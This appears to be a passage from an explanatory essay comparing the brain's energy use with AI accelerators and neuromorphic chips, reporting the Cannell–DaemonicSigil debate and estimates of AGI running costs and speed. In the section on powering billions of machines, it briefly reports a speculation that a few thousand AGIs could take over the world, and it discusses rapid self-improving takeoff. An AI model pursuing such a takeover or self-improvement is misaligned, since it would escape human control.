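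None of these figures includes learning, at which the brain is still far more energy-efficient. Olin-Ammentorp estimates that 25 years of human life, at 100 watts for the whole body, use as much energy as training a model with 10 billion weights, which is small by current standards. According to *Information thermodynamics* (2024), a review of the physics of brain computation, the slow chemical signalling behind changes in synapses needs only about 4 to 11% of the energy that the brain uses for synaptic transmission at low firing rates. Learning adds little to the brain's energy use, whereas training a model takes a large amount of energy on top of what is needed to run it.

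### Energy per synaptic operation

Words are a rough measure because much thinking does not involve them. Olin-Ammentorp therefore also compares synaptic operations with multiplications on a chip. He takes an average firing rate of 0.7 spikes per second and 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses:

0.7 × (10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵) = 7 × 10¹³ to 7 × 10¹⁴ operations per second

At 20 watts, the brain's synaptic operations work out to 3.5 to 35 trillion per joule. In a survey of 170 AI accelerators, most fell below the lower figure, though some that use low-precision four-bit or eight-bit numbers approached or exceeded it. One extrapolation of the efficiency trend suggests that within about ten years a digital multiplication could take no more energy than a synaptic operation.

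The MI455X, the AMD chip described earlier, is already near that point on paper. Handling one synapse takes a multiplication and an addition, or two FLOP. At its rated speed and an estimated 2,000 watts, the chip performs about 1.3 trillion such pairs per joule with sixteen-bit numbers and 10 trillion with four-bit numbers, which is within the brain's range.

Rated speeds make the chip look better than it is, because they count multiplications by zero as useful work and leave out the time and energy spent moving data. A synapse also does more than a multiplier, since it stores its own weight and can change it. But the comparison could also overrate the brain, because nobody knows how many synaptic operations it takes to do the work of one multiplication in a well-designed model.

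### Deriving the Landauer limit

Brains and chips can both be compared with the Landauer limit, a physical limit on the energy efficiency of computation. Suppose a machine resets a memory cell to 0, whether it held a 0 or a 1. The cell's two possible states have become one. The second law of thermodynamics does not allow the total number of possible states of the cell and its surroundings to fall, so the number of possible states of the surroundings must at least double.

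Physicists measure this with entropy, which is proportional to the logarithm of the number of possible states. Going from two states to one lowers the cell's entropy by k ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. Releasing heat Q into surroundings at temperature T raises their entropy by Q/T. So Q/T must be at least k ln 2, and at body temperature (310 kelvin) this gives

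Q ≥ kT ln 2 = 1.38 × 10⁻²³ × 310 × 0.693 ≈ 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules

Dividing 20 watts by this energy gives 7 × 10²¹ erasures per second, the starting point for Carlsmith's limit method. Most of the dispute is conducted in electronvolts (eV). One electronvolt is 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules, so the limit is a little under 0.02 eV per bit.

The limit applies only to erasing information. A reversible computer, which would keep enough information to run each step backwards, could in principle avoid it. Brains and current chips both erase information constantly.

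Transistors and neurons both use far more energy per operation than the physical minimum for erasing one bit. *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* (2023) gives about 10⁻¹⁷ joules for switching a transistor, a few thousand times that minimum. A spike in a cortical neuron uses about 23 trillionths of a joule according to *Computational capacity of pyramidal neurons in the cerebral cortex* (2020), enough to erase 7.8 billion bits at the minimum energy. But one spike affects thousands of synapses, each of which may do more than process a single bit, so the energy of a spike alone is not enough to determine how much the brain wastes.

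### Half a million or ten

Yudkowsky argued in a 2021 critique of biology-based AGI forecasts that the brain leaves plenty of room for improvement. He contrasted it with ATP synthase, the enzyme that makes the cell's energy carrier. This enzyme may be close to 100% efficient, but it is more than 1.5 billion years old and all of metabolism depends on it. Neurons have to pump thousands of ions in and out of every stretch of axon and dendrite before the next spike. He wrote that this makes the brain's computation about half a million times less efficient than the thermodynamic limit for its temperature. The biological software for general intelligence is much younger than neurons, so he expected it to be far from optimal too.

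In *Brain Efficiency*, Cannell (2022) explains why it matters how far the brain's energy use is above the practical minimum. If it is a million times above, hardware could improve another millionfold after machines caught up with the brain. This might take two decades at the usual pace, but AI might make it happen much faster. If the brain is already near the minimum, matching it uses up most of the possible improvement, and takeoff has to be slower. Cannell thinks the brain is near the minimum, and gives three reasons for putting that minimum far above Landauer's figure.

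One reason is reliability. He argues that a bit held with only 0.02 eV is useless because random heat gives it the wrong value 49% of the time. The error rate falls to 1% at 0.1 eV and becomes negligible at around 1 eV. A reliable bit would need about fifty times the textbook minimum energy.

Synapses are also analogue, working with graded values that Cannell assumes have a precision of about eight bits, or 256 levels. An analogue device represents a value by a number of charge carriers, such as ions, and this number varies randomly by about its square root. To tell 256 levels apart, the device needs roughly 256², or 65,000, carriers. Cannell notes that a similar number of ions crosses the membrane when a typical synapse transmits a signal. At 0.1 eV per carrier, one multiplication takes more than 6,000 eV, and all the brain's synapses together need at least 0.1 to 1 watt.

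The remaining reason is wiring. Cannell models a wire as a row of tiles about a nanometre long, each of which uses up to 1 eV to copy the bit from its neighbour. The total is about 100 femtojoules (10⁻¹³ joules) per bit per millimetre, which is close to what wires on real chips use. On this model, the brain's axons and dendrites use another 0.1 to 1 watt.

Cannell assumes that the brain uses about 10 watts for computing and concludes that this is within roughly a factor of ten of the minimum power for its size. His own ranges allow a wider gap. He estimates that synapses and wiring together need 0.2 to 2 watts, which is between a fiftieth and a fifth of the 10 watts.

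The estimate also depends heavily on the assumption of eight-bit precision. Cannell cites direct measurements that put the average precision of synapses in the hippocampus, a region important for memory, at around five bits. At five bits, the same calculation needs 64 times fewer carriers. He grants that most synapses are less precise than he assumed, but argues that the precise ones would still account for most of the energy.

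He applied similar reasoning to computers and estimated that the GPUs of 2021 were within one or two orders of magnitude of their limits. In *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* (2023), he wrote that chipmakers were running out of ways to shrink their circuits while the brain was still more efficient than their chips. He argued that if the brain used a million times more energy than necessary, chips should have overtaken it long before chipmakers reached that point.

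### DaemonicSigil's reply

In *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* (2023), the pseudonymous writer DaemonicSigil argues against all three additions to the limit.

The objection on reliability is that the energy needed to protect a bit doesn't all have to become waste heat when the bit is erased. A machine may need 1 eV to protect a bit from thermal noise, but in principle it can recover all of that energy except the Landauer minimum, however reliable the bit was.

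As for the 6,000 eV, a machine does not have to multiply by counting ions. A digital multiplication of two eight-bit numbers needs to erase at most the sixteen bits of the inputs:

2 × 8 × 0.02 eV = 0.32 eV

This is nearly 20,000 times less than Cannell's figure. If the brain needs its noise, that does not support Cannell's figure either, because taking in a random bit from the surroundings yields energy instead of using it.

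Moving a bit also has no minimum energy requirement. DaemonicSigil imagines a hard drive drifting through space, which carries its data any distance without using energy. Light and superconducting wires can also carry signals without the losses of ordinary wires. Cannell had called both impractical inside a chip, but that is an engineering claim, and DaemonicSigil's main complaint was that Cannell presented such claims as thermodynamics. New technology may make superconductors practical on a chip, but it can't overcome the second law.

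Cannell answered that he had always meant conventional irreversible computers, which include the brain and are the only kind people know how to build. In these machines, all the energy of a bit does turn into heat. He also said that the 0.32 eV figure leaves out the circuits and wires that a real multiplier needs. Reversible computers might be more efficient, but almost nobody works on them and they may never be practical at room temperature. When a commenter objected that "near thermodynamic limits" suggests a much stronger claim, he agreed that he should say "limits for conventional computation".

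With that qualification, both numbers can be correct, because DaemonicSigil's 0.32 eV is a minimum for any machine that erases its inputs and Cannell's 6,000 eV is an estimate for one type of device. But the qualification weakens Cannell's case against Yudkowsky, who had compared the brain with the thermodynamic limit. Cannell thinks Yudkowsky must also have had conventional machines in mind, because Yudkowsky blamed the waste on ion pumps, which would be irrelevant in a comparison with exotic machines.

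### What a synapse accomplishes

Two days after DaemonicSigil's reply, Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel posted *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell's Brain Efficiency* (2023). He found Cannell's analysis impressive but could not judge it himself. One commenter asked how the brain could be near the limit when a synapse uses about 10,000 transmitter molecules to pass on a spike and then has to take them back up, and thousands of ions flow through the membrane and have to be pumped out again. Cannell replied that a synapse stores a weight, multiplies by it and adjusts it, and needs many carriers to do this precisely enough, but the commenter was not persuaded that it needs 10,000.

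Much of the disagreement is therefore about how much useful work a synapse does. Sandberg (2016), in *Energetics of the brain and AI*, used a mathematical model of neurons in which each spike loses about one bit of information. In this model, the whole brain loses 10¹¹ bits per second, which would require less than a billionth of a watt at the Landauer limit. The table shows how far the brain's 20-watt power use exceeds the minimum under different assumptions, using Olin-Ammentorp's range for synaptic operations.

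| Useful work | Minimum power | Brain's power as a multiple |
|---|---|---|
| One bit per spike (Sandberg) | 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ W | 7 × 10¹⁰ |
| One bit per synaptic operation | 2 × 10⁻⁷ to 2 × 10⁻⁶ W | 10⁷ to 10⁸ |
| Sixteen bits per synaptic operation (DaemonicSigil's multiplication) | 3 × 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁵ W | 6 × 10⁵ to 6 × 10⁶ |
| 6,000 eV per synaptic operation (Cannell, without wiring) | 0.07 to 0.7 W | 30 to 300 |

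Yudkowsky's half a million is close to the lower end of the third row. Sandberg also shows how the brain can appear close to the Landauer limit. A detailed simulation of the electrical currents at a synapse takes about 1.2 million FLOP/s. If each FLOP erases one bit, he calculates that a computer simulating every synapse this way at the limit would need about a seventeenth of the brain's power, but he uses too low a value for the limit, and the correct one gives about a seventh. A simpler neuron model that may capture the same behaviour needs a hundredth of the arithmetic, which would put the brain a hundred times further from the limit.

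Which of these counts is right depends on which of a synapse's activities matter for thinking, and that cannot be determined from physics. An AI may not need to reproduce any of them. Sandberg points out that a person takes about an hour to sort a list of a thousand items, while a computer does it in microseconds. The person's brain uses about 72,000 joules in that hour, nearly all of it on activity that sorting does not require. He concludes that the brain's energy use proves only that a system this efficient can exist, and that other systems might do the same mental work with far less energy.

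### Wires and the review prize

In *My side of an argument with Jacob Cannell about chip interconnect losses* (2023), Byrnes agreed with DaemonicSigil that the minimum energy needed to move a bit along a wire is zero, or close enough to ignore, and explained why real chips use so much more.

A transistor needs about 500 millivolts to switch reliably, but about 0.7 millivolts would be enough to send a bit down a wire without losing it in the noise. Chips use the higher voltage for both because that is simplest. The energy needed to charge a wire grows with the square of the voltage, so using a voltage several hundred times too high takes roughly a million times more energy than necessary.

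Byrnes's estimate for wires at 500 millivolts was close to Cannell's supposed limit, so he could explain why Cannell's figure matched real chips without accepting it as a limit. Engineers could in principle lower the voltage with tiny converters at each transistor or with new kinds of switches, and some of these have been demonstrated in laboratories. Byrnes thought the physics was sound but did not expect commercial chips to use these methods soon.

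He also rejected the idea that a wire copies its bit from tile to tile. Copying a bit costs energy because it reduces the possible states of two cells from four (00, 01, 10 and 11) to two (00 and 11). But along a wire a tenth of a millimetre long, the voltage rises practically everywhere at once, so neighbouring stretches never hold different values that would have to be erased.

After Ege Erdil suggested testing the supposed limit on a real cable, another contestant did so with a commercial 100-metre coaxial cable. If 1 watt goes in at one end, 0.094 watts come out at the other and 0.906 turn into heat. The cable can carry up to about 160 billion bits per second, so the loss is about 0.05 femtojoules per bit per millimetre. That is 1/200 of the 10 femtojoules that Cannell gave as the minimum even with elaborate error correction. A thick cable can't replace the microscopic wires in a chip,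 but a law for all metal wires would have to cover it.

Gietelink Oldenziel announced the results in July 2023, in *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony*. Erdil, DaemonicSigil, Byrnes and spxtr received $150 each, and Cannell paid part of the prize money. The prizes rewarded new and substantial technical arguments. Gietelink Oldenziel judged as a layman and had said that he would not rule on who was right. He had once given a talk on Cannell's ideas, but he was now "much more skeptical" and thought the tile model was probably invalid. He still considered many of Cannell's points about design trade-offs sensible.

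The critics' argument about physics succeeds, but it does not refute the weaker claim that ordinary chips, built roughly as they are now, cannot become a million times more efficient.

### What one machine would cost to run

The physicist Lawrence Krauss claimed in 2015 that energy was a severe obstacle to building a computer with the capability of a human mind. He wrote that such a computer would need more than 10 terawatts, about half of the power humanity was using. He expected computers' energy efficiency to double every three years, which meant they would take about 120 years to match the brain's.

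Sandberg calculated how many operations per second Krauss's 10 terawatts implied. The average computer then in use, including many old ones, needed about 25 billionths of a joule per operation, so 10 terawatts would power 4 × 10²⁰ operations per second, more than most estimates of what the brain does. He added that one can get any energy figure one likes by choosing the number of operations to suit. Newer hardware also uses less energy per operation. MI455X chips could do 4 × 10²⁰ sixteen-bit operations per second on about 160 megawatts, some 60,000 times less than Krauss's figure. For Carlsmith's 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, the power falls to 400 watts.

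A participant in the prize discussion compared the cost of an AGI's electricity with human wages. If an AGI needed 1,000 times as much power as a brain for the same performance, it would draw 20 kilowatts. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, its electricity would cost $2 an hour, well below the participant's local minimum wage. If cooling and other equipment doubled the power, the cost would be $4 an hour. Electricity alone would reach $20 an hour only at 200 kilowatts, or 10,000 times the brain's power.

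Twenty kilowatts can power about ten MI455X chips, which have a combined rating of 5 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s. That is fifty times the figure Carlsmith considers probably sufficient and half the upper limit of his mechanistic range. Unless the brain's computation lies well above that range, or chips achieve only a small part of their rated speed, the cost of electricity will not prevent anyone from running one AGI.

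The dispute between Yudkowsky and Cannell hardly affects this calculation. They disagree about how much less energy than the brain a machine could use, but an AGI would be worth running even if it used far more. Byrnes joined the argument about wires although he thought it made no difference to the dangers of AI. Cannell largely accepted the point about cost, except for robots, which have to carry their power supply or their computer with them.

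### Power for billions of machines

Energy matters much more when the question is how many AGIs the world could run. Cannell replied to the argument about wages that the whole world produced less than 5 terawatts. If all of it went to machines that each drew 20 kilowatts, they would number

5 × 10¹² W ÷ 2 × 10⁴ W = 250 million

The brains of 8 billion people use about 0.16 terawatts in total. Running 8 billion machines would take 160 terawatts at 20 kilowatts each, which is 32 times Cannell's figure for the world, or 8 terawatts at 1 kilowatt each. A factor of twenty in efficiency therefore greatly affects whether machines could outnumber people, though it makes little difference to whether a company can afford one AGI.

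Even 250 million machines would be a very large workforce. A machine that runs around the clock works about four times as many hours as a person on a forty-hour week, so they would do the work of about a billion people if each were as capable and as fast as a human. The participant who had raised the argument about wages thought that 5,000 machines might already be enough to take over the world, given how much harm individual dictators have done. Both sides expected chips to run out long before electricity.

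That expectation dates from 2023, and electricity has since become scarcer where AI companies need it. Chung and colleagues describe many AI data centres as limited by power, because new power plants and grid connections take years to build. A site with a fixed power supply can do more computing only by using less energy per computation. At 20 kilowatts per system, a one-gigawatt site could run 50,000 AGIs, and halving the power per system would double that number without a new power plant.

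Cannell's argument matters for takeoff because, if chips cannot become much more efficient, an AI that wants more computation has to wait for more chips and more power. Recent generations of hardware have brought only modest gains in efficiency. Chung and colleagues found that the B200 used a median of 35% less energy per token than the older H100 at the same response times. At that rate, a tenfold improvement would take about five generations.

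But building more hardware and writing better software are both ways around the limit. A commenter under *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* objected that a superintelligence could build a brain the size of a factory, and did not see why energy density should matter. Another recalled a comparison with birds, which may use fewer calories per mile than a jet but cannot match its speed or carry its passengers. Cannell accepted that AI could eventually surpass people in these ways, but he was arguing against a scenario in which a system rewrites its own code and becomes vastly more capable within hours or days, with no time to build anything.

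A limit on joules per operation does little to rule out that scenario, because better software would let the machine think with fewer operations. Cannell answers that evolution shaped the brain's learning procedure over the same period as its hardware, so if one is efficient, the other probably is too. He calls this argument "softer and less quantitative" than the one about energy.

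## Memory, wiring and brain-like chips

A synapse both stores a weight and applies it, so the brain never has to fetch weights from elsewhere. An accelerator keeps its weights in separate memory chips and has to move each one to the arithmetic circuits before using it. This difference is the brain's main structural advantage over conventional hardware. It also makes that hardware better suited to running many copies of a mind than to running one very fast.

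According to *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (Patel and Singh, 2026), reading 64 bits from off-chip memory takes 1,300 to 2,600 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), while an arithmetic operation on the chip takes only a few.

### One step of a large model

Suppose an MI455X, the AMD accelerator described earlier, runs a language model with 70 billion weights of sixteen bits each. The weights take up 140 gigabytes, which fits in the chip's 432 gigabytes of memory. To write one token, the chip has to read every weight once and do two FLOP with it:

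Reading: 140 GB ÷ 23.3 TB/s = 6 milliseconds

Arithmetic: 1.4 × 10¹¹ FLOP ÷ 5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s = 0.028 milliseconds

The arithmetic circuits are therefore busy for about 0.5% of the time, but they still draw power while idle (*Rethinking Heterogeneous System Disaggregation for Subquadratic Attention*, 2026). At an estimated 2,000 watts, the chip uses about 12 joules in those 6 milliseconds. By Patel and Singh's figures, reading the weights alone would take 23 to 46 joules. Those figures describe older hardware, and the stacked memory on current accelerators must take considerably less energy to read. Patel and Singh still conclude that data movement accounts for most of the energy.

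Six milliseconds is also a best case. *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited* (2026) reports tests of four NVIDIA GPUs, each generating text for a single user. The L4, a small GPU with slow memory, reached 81% of its rated memory bandwidth, but the much faster H100 reached only 27% of its own.

Besides the weights, the chip must read a record of the conversation so far, called the key-value cache. For a Llama 3 model with 70 billion weights, Patel and Singh calculate that the cache grows from 1.3 gigabytes at about 4,000 tokens to 43 gigabytes at 128,000. Reading a user's prompt is much more efficient than writing a reply, because the chip can process all the prompt's tokens together, fetching each weight once and using it many times.

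### A network the size of a brain

In *Brain Efficiency*, Cannell assumes 2 × 10¹⁴ synapses that each store about five bits. A network of that size needs

2 × 10¹⁴ × 5 bits = 10¹⁵ bits = 125 terabytes

At 432 gigabytes per chip, the network would need about 290 MI455X chips. If they all read their share of the weights at the same time, one pass through the network takes 432 GB ÷ 23.3 TB/s = 18.5 milliseconds, which allows 54 passes per second. NVIDIA lists 288 gigabytes and 19.2 terabytes per second for its Rubin GPU, so the same network would need about 430 Rubin GPUs and take 15 milliseconds per pass.

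That pace is close to the brain's. Cannell estimates that a group of neurons takes about 10 milliseconds to combine a few spikes and pass on the result, which allows about 100 steps per second. But the 290 chips would draw roughly 580 kilowatts, about 29,000 times as much power as a brain.

The brain's long-term storage capacity is uncertain. Olin-Ammentorp estimates it at 59 to 590 terabytes, or the memory of about 140 to 1,400 MI455X chips. These figures leave out the wiring. A computer that stores a sparse network as a list has to record which neurons each synapse connects, and identifying one neuron among 86 billion takes 37 bits. Adding one address to each five-bit weight brings the total to about 1,050 terabytes, or 2,400 chips, though the many connections between neighbouring neurons could use shorter addresses. The brain doesn't need addresses because the routes of its axons determine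 which neurons connect.

An AGI may need much less memory than a brain. According to *BOOST* (2026), the language model DeepSeek R1 has 670 gigabytes of weights, less than a hundredth of the brain's estimated 125 terabytes. Two MI455X chips can hold the weights.

### Batching and the price of the first copy

Serving many users at once, which engineers call batching, puts the idle arithmetic circuits to work, because the chip applies each weight it fetches to every user's current token. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) gives the formula for a table of N × K sixteen-bit weights and a batch of M tokens:

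2MNK FLOP ÷ 2NK bytes = M FLOP per byte

An MI455X can do about 215 FLOP in the time it takes to read one byte, so in principle about 215 users could each get a token in the 6 milliseconds that one user's token takes. The benefit is smaller in practice because each user has a separate key-value cache, which the chips must also read at every step. For DeepSeek R1, *BOOST* gives a cache size of one gigabyte per user at 32,000 tokens, so 215 users would add 215 gigabytes of reading per step.

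Olin-Ammentorp describes the effect on energy with a simple formula for a batch of b users:

E(b) = (mb + k) ÷ b = m + k/b

Here k is the energy for loading the weights, which all users share, and m is the energy each user's own work takes. With a large enough batch, k/b is so small that adding more users saves almost no energy and mainly makes everyone wait longer.

In the brain-sized network, a five-bit weight takes up 0.625 bytes and needs two FLOP per pass, so one copy uses only 3.2 of the 215 FLOP available per byte. The 290 chips could therefore run about 67 copies at the same pace with sixteen-bit arithmetic, or several hundred if four-bit arithmetic were precise enough. Each copy would need some extra memory for its current activity. Running 67 copies would cut the power from 580 kilowatts for one mind to about 9 kilowatts per mind.

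Cannell made this argument for 2021 hardware in *Brain Efficiency*. He estimated that one GPU could do enough arithmetic to run a brain-sized network at the brain's slow pace, but had less than a thousandth of the memory needed. About 1,000 GPUs could hold the network and run about 1,000 copies of it, using around a kilowatt or less per copy. He also estimated that reading all the weights once from off-chip memory would take almost 3 kilojoules, so 100 reads per second would draw about 300 kilowatts. Running a single copy would still need all 300 kilowatts.

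Present hardware is therefore better suited to running many copies of a mind than to running one mind fast. Speeding up a single mind requires spreading its weights over more chips, so that each chip has less to read. Ten times as many chips make it at most ten times faster, and nine-tenths of their memory stays empty. Up to a point, extra copies can run on the same chips, using arithmetic capacity that would otherwise be idle.

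However, copies can share a memory read only while their weights are identical. If each copy kept learning by changing its own weights, as people do, the chips would have to store and fetch each copy's changed weights separately, so batching would help much less.

### Traversed edges per second

AI Impacts' *Brain performance in TEPS* gives the details behind the group's communication estimate mentioned earlier. Its unit is traversed edges per second (TEPS), the technical name for links followed per second. In the standard test, a computer starts at one point of a large random network and spreads outwards until it has followed every link. For the brain, AI Impacts multiplied the number of synapses by the average firing rate:

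(1.8 to 3.2 × 10¹⁴ synapses) × (0.1 to 2 spikes per second) = 0.18 to 6.4 × 10¹⁴ TEPS

The best supercomputer on the 2014 ranking, Sequoia, reached 2.3 × 10¹³ TEPS, so the brain's rate was at most about thirty times as high. Matching the brain would have cost $4,700 to $170,000 an hour at the prices of the time. AI Impacts guessed that the cost would fall below $100 an hour within seven to fourteen years, but was very unsure how fast prices would drop.

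This measure is appealing because spikes are easier to count than whatever operations a neuron performs internally. But the test may be harder than the brain's task, since many of the brain's connections are local and the test's random network lacks that structure. AI Impacts also assumes that a spike carries no more information than a step in the test, and ignores communication within neurons.

### Sparse signals and wiring in three dimensions

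A computer that reads all the weights of the brain-sized network 54 times a second reads far more than the brain uses. At an average of one spike per second, each synapse is active about once a second, so the weights in use amount to 125 terabytes per second. Six MI455X chips have enough bandwidth to read that much, but storing the network takes 290.

Nobody knows in advance which weights the next spikes will need, and those weights are scattered across memory. GPUs are built for dense tables of numbers and, as Patel and Singh note, exploit such irregular patterns poorly. A regular pattern with two zeros in every four weights works well on GPUs but at most halves the arithmetic.

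Many language models use a coarser kind of sparsity called mixture of experts, in which each token passes through only a few large blocks of weights. Mixtral 8×7B, for example, uses 12.9 billion of its 46.7 billion weights per token. All the weights still have to stay in memory, and users can share a read of a block from memory only if their tokens need the same block.

The brain also needs energy to move information. *Neuromorphic Computing for Low-Power Artificial Intelligence* (Katti, Chaudhari and Jariwala, 2026) cites an estimate that the cortex's grey matter uses about 1.67 watts for communication and only 0.05 watts for computation. However, the brain does not have to transport connection weights. Cannell points out that it sends one signal per neuron over long distances, while a GPU moves the connection weights, which are about 10,000 times as numerous.

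Wiring in three dimensions shortens the distances signals travel, but chips are mostly flat, and heat is a major reason. An H100 releases up to 700 watts from a package with about 8 square centimetres of processor silicon, or 86 watts per square centimetre. A sphere with the brain's volume has a surface of about 590 square centimetres, so the brain's 20 watts come to 0.03 watts per square centimetre. Engineers stack memory chips, but many stacked layers of processors that each used as much power as an H100 would produce far more heat than engineers could remove.

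A flat layout also limits bandwidth. If engineers halve the size of every feature on a chip, they can fit four times as many transistors, but Cannell estimates that the number of wires leaving the chip at best doubles. Katti and colleagues think that three-dimensional stacks of processing and memory could greatly reduce the energy used for communication, if signals are sparse enough to keep the stack cool.

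### What neuromorphic chips have achieved

Neuromorphic chips copy features of the brain, such as storing weights beside the circuits that use them or working only when a signal arrives. Intel's Loihi 2 chip does both. It has 120 small cores with their own memory and can hold a million artificial neurons and 120 million synapses. Hala Point, a system at Sandia National Laboratories since 2024, combines 1,152 of these chips. At full capacity it can hold about 140 billion synapses, roughly 1/1,400 of Cannell's figure for the brain.

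The largest savings come from very small tasks. In *All On-Board* (2026), a Loihi 2 chip ran a simulation of a cart and learned to balance a pole on it, using less than a thousandth of the energy of an ordinary processor. Sending data to and from a chip can cancel much of such a saving. *A Spiking Sequence Generator for Polar Trajectories on Neuromorphic Hardware* (2026) reports that SpiNNaker2, another neuromorphic chip, ran a small simulation faster and with less energy than a conventional processor or a GPU. But it used 10 to 100 times as much energy as they did to communicate with the rest of the system, and its advantage shrank once that energy was counted.

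Abreu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Neuromorphic Principles for Efficient Large Language Models on Intel Loihi 2*, tried a language model with 370 million weights. Each weight was either zero or plus or minus one shared value, so additions could replace most multiplications. The model also used a fixed-size memory instead of a growing key-value cache. The researchers built one block of the model on a chip and estimated the whole model's performance from preliminary tests.

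| Writing for one user | Tokens per second | Joules per token |
|---|---|---|
| Loihi 2, 370 million weights | 41.5 | 0.4 |
| H100, same model | 13 | 10 |
| Jetson Orin Nano (a small GPU module), different model of 400 million weights | 15 | 0.7 |

The H100 does badly here because a tiny model with one user leaves most of the chip idle. When the H100 processed a prompt of 16,000 tokens at once, it used a quarter of Loihi's energy per token. In *Eventprop training for efficient neuromorphic applications* (2025), larger batches also cut the energy per sample of a Jetson, a small GPU, by up to a factor of 20, but lengthened delays. The 0.15 joules per token that Chung and colleagues measured on a busy B200 GPU is less than half of Loihi's figure, even though the B200 ran a model 86 times as large.

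IBM's NorthPole is less like a brain because it doesn't use spikes, but it keeps all weights in memory spread among its arithmetic circuits. *A Scalable NorthPole System with End-to-End Vertical Integration* (DeBole, Appuswamy and colleagues, 2025) describes a rack of 288 NorthPole cards that draws 30 kilowatts and has a total memory bandwidth of 3.7 million gigabytes per second. The rack runs three copies of a model with 8 billion weights, and each user gets a token every 2.8 milliseconds. If each copy serves 28 users, the rack uses about one joule per token. The response time is excellent, but the energy use per token is not a record low.

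NorthPole's weakness is memory capacity. Fast on-chip memory takes six transistors per bit, so each chip holds only 224 megabytes. DeBole and colleagues calculate that a model with 120 billion weights needs 440 cards in two racks. The model takes up 60 gigabytes at four bits per weight, a small part of one MI455X's memory. The next table shows how much hardware each approach would need to store the brain-sized network. Darwin Monkey is a Chinese neuromorphic system with 960 chips and 100 billion synapses.

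| Hardware | Units needed for 2 × 10¹⁴ synapses | Power |
|---|---|---|
| MI455X | 290 chips | 0.6 MW |
| Darwin Monkey | 2,000 systems | 4 MW |
| NorthPole | 1,900 racks | 58 MW |

NorthPole could read the whole network about a thousand times faster than the MI455X chips, so it would use roughly a tenth of the energy per read. But for a mind of this size running at human speed, the conventional MI455X chips need the least power of the three because their memory is much denser.

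Neuromorphic chips do not always use less energy per operation than GPUs either. Katti and colleagues list SpiNNaker2 at 6.4 trillion operations per joule and the H100 at 5.65 trillion, but both figures are generous. *The SpiNNaker2 chip* (2026) reports a measured maximum of 2.7 trillion on ordinary neural networks. The H100 figure is based on a headline speed that assumes half the weights are zero. On dense work, the two chips would be about equal, which is respectable for SpiNNaker2 because its manufacturing technology is much older.

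Patel and Singh conclude that no current neuromorphic chip can run a frontier language model, and that the largest spiking language models are a hundred to a thousand times smaller than the models companies deploy. Katti and colleagues add that spiking networks are hard to train and program, so developers usually train a network on GPUs and transfer it afterwards. They expect neuromorphic chips to be used in robots and sensors sooner than in data centres. *Hardware Acceleration for Neural Networks* (2025) also describes them as specialised, low-power chips that work alongside GPUs.

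Some of the gap may reflect how much people have invested in GPUs. *The Giant Hippocampus* (2026) describes a cycle in which researchers choose models that run well on GPUs, and the success of those models funds better GPUs and software. The dominance of GPUs therefore does not prove that their organisation is best for intelligence, but any rival has to beat hardware that improves every year.

### Whether efficient AGI hardware must be brain-like

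Cannell thinks that running an AGI on the brain's 10 or 20 watts will probably require brain-like hardware. His argument from organisation is that the larger a separate memory grows, the farther its data has to travel, so processing data where it is stored becomes more attractive as systems grow. This argument does not depend on the disputed claim that the brain is near the physical limits of efficiency.

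Some chipmakers are bringing memory and computation closer together, as the brain does. Groq's language chip keeps its weights in 230 megabytes of on-chip memory with a bandwidth of about 80 terabytes per second. Patel and Singh report that NVIDIA licensed Groq's technology in December 2025, reportedly for about $20 billion, and NVIDIA now offers Groq racks to work alongside its Rubin GPUs. Samsung has put arithmetic circuits inside memory chips, where they can use four times the bandwidth available outside. None of these designs uses spikes, so engineers can shorten the path to memory without adopting the rest of the brain's organisation. However, the designs have less memory capacity, and a model with 70 billion weights takes about 576 Groq chips.

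The argument for keeping memory separate from processing is that electronics is fast. A synapse is active only about once a second, so the brain needs one for every weight. An electronic multiplier can do a billion multiplications a second, so if every weight had its own multiplier, nearly all the multipliers would be idle. It is cheaper to store the weights in dense memory and use fewer multipliers, especially when each read from memory serves many users.

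Zador and colleagues object that nearly all investment in AI goes into one approach, dense, synchronous computation. They argue that robots and continual learning will need sparse, event-driven and local processing. The case for brain-like chips is strong for a robot working alone, which has little power and cannot use batching. Their examples of what AI still does badly, such as making an omelette in an unfamiliar kitchen, are weaker evidence for such chips, because better training or algorithms might solve those problems on a GPU.

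Cannell estimates that each copy would draw a kilowatt or less on ordinary GPUs, which costs at most about 10 cents an hour at the electricity price used earlier. Even on his numbers, developers could run AGI on conventional hardware first and switch to brain-like chips later to cut its power use by up to another factor of a hundred.

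## How fast a machine can think

Current accelerators are better suited to running many copies of a mind than to running one very fast mind. Some writers nevertheless conclude that machines will think thousands of times faster than people, because a transistor switches millions of times faster than a neuron fires. Critics reply that any useful step of thought takes more than one clock cycle, and that the speed at which language models generate text is a better guide. That speed has risen a great deal since the critics first made the point.

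### From switching speed to thinking speed

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), in a passage reprinted in AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents*, put the peak rate of neurons at about 200 spikes per second and the clock speed of a microprocessor at about 2 billion cycles per second, a ratio of ten million. Bostrom did not claim that machines would think ten million times faster. Like Yudkowsky, he argued that the brain has to work in parallel because in under a second it has time for little more than a hundred sequential steps, and perhaps only a few dozen. Many important computer algorithms are hard to run in parallel, so he expected a mind that combined the brain's parallel pattern-matching with fast sequential processing to do many tasks far more efficiently.

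Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, do give a figure for thinking speed in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They explain it on the book's website, in *How smart could a superintelligence get?*. Transistors switch at least a billion times per second, and by their account even the fastest neurons fire only a hundred times:

10⁹ ÷ 100 = 10⁷ switches in the time of one spike

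10⁷ ÷ 1,000 = 10,000 times faster

The 1,000 allows for the switches that must happen in sequence to do the work of a spike. Hundreds of transistors may represent each neuron, but they work at the same time, so they add to the machine's cost but not to the delay. The 1,000 doesn't cover deciding whether a neuron fires, though Yudkowsky and Soares would be surprised if that took well over 1,000 switches in sequence. They offer the figure as a lower bound on what physics allows, not as a forecast.

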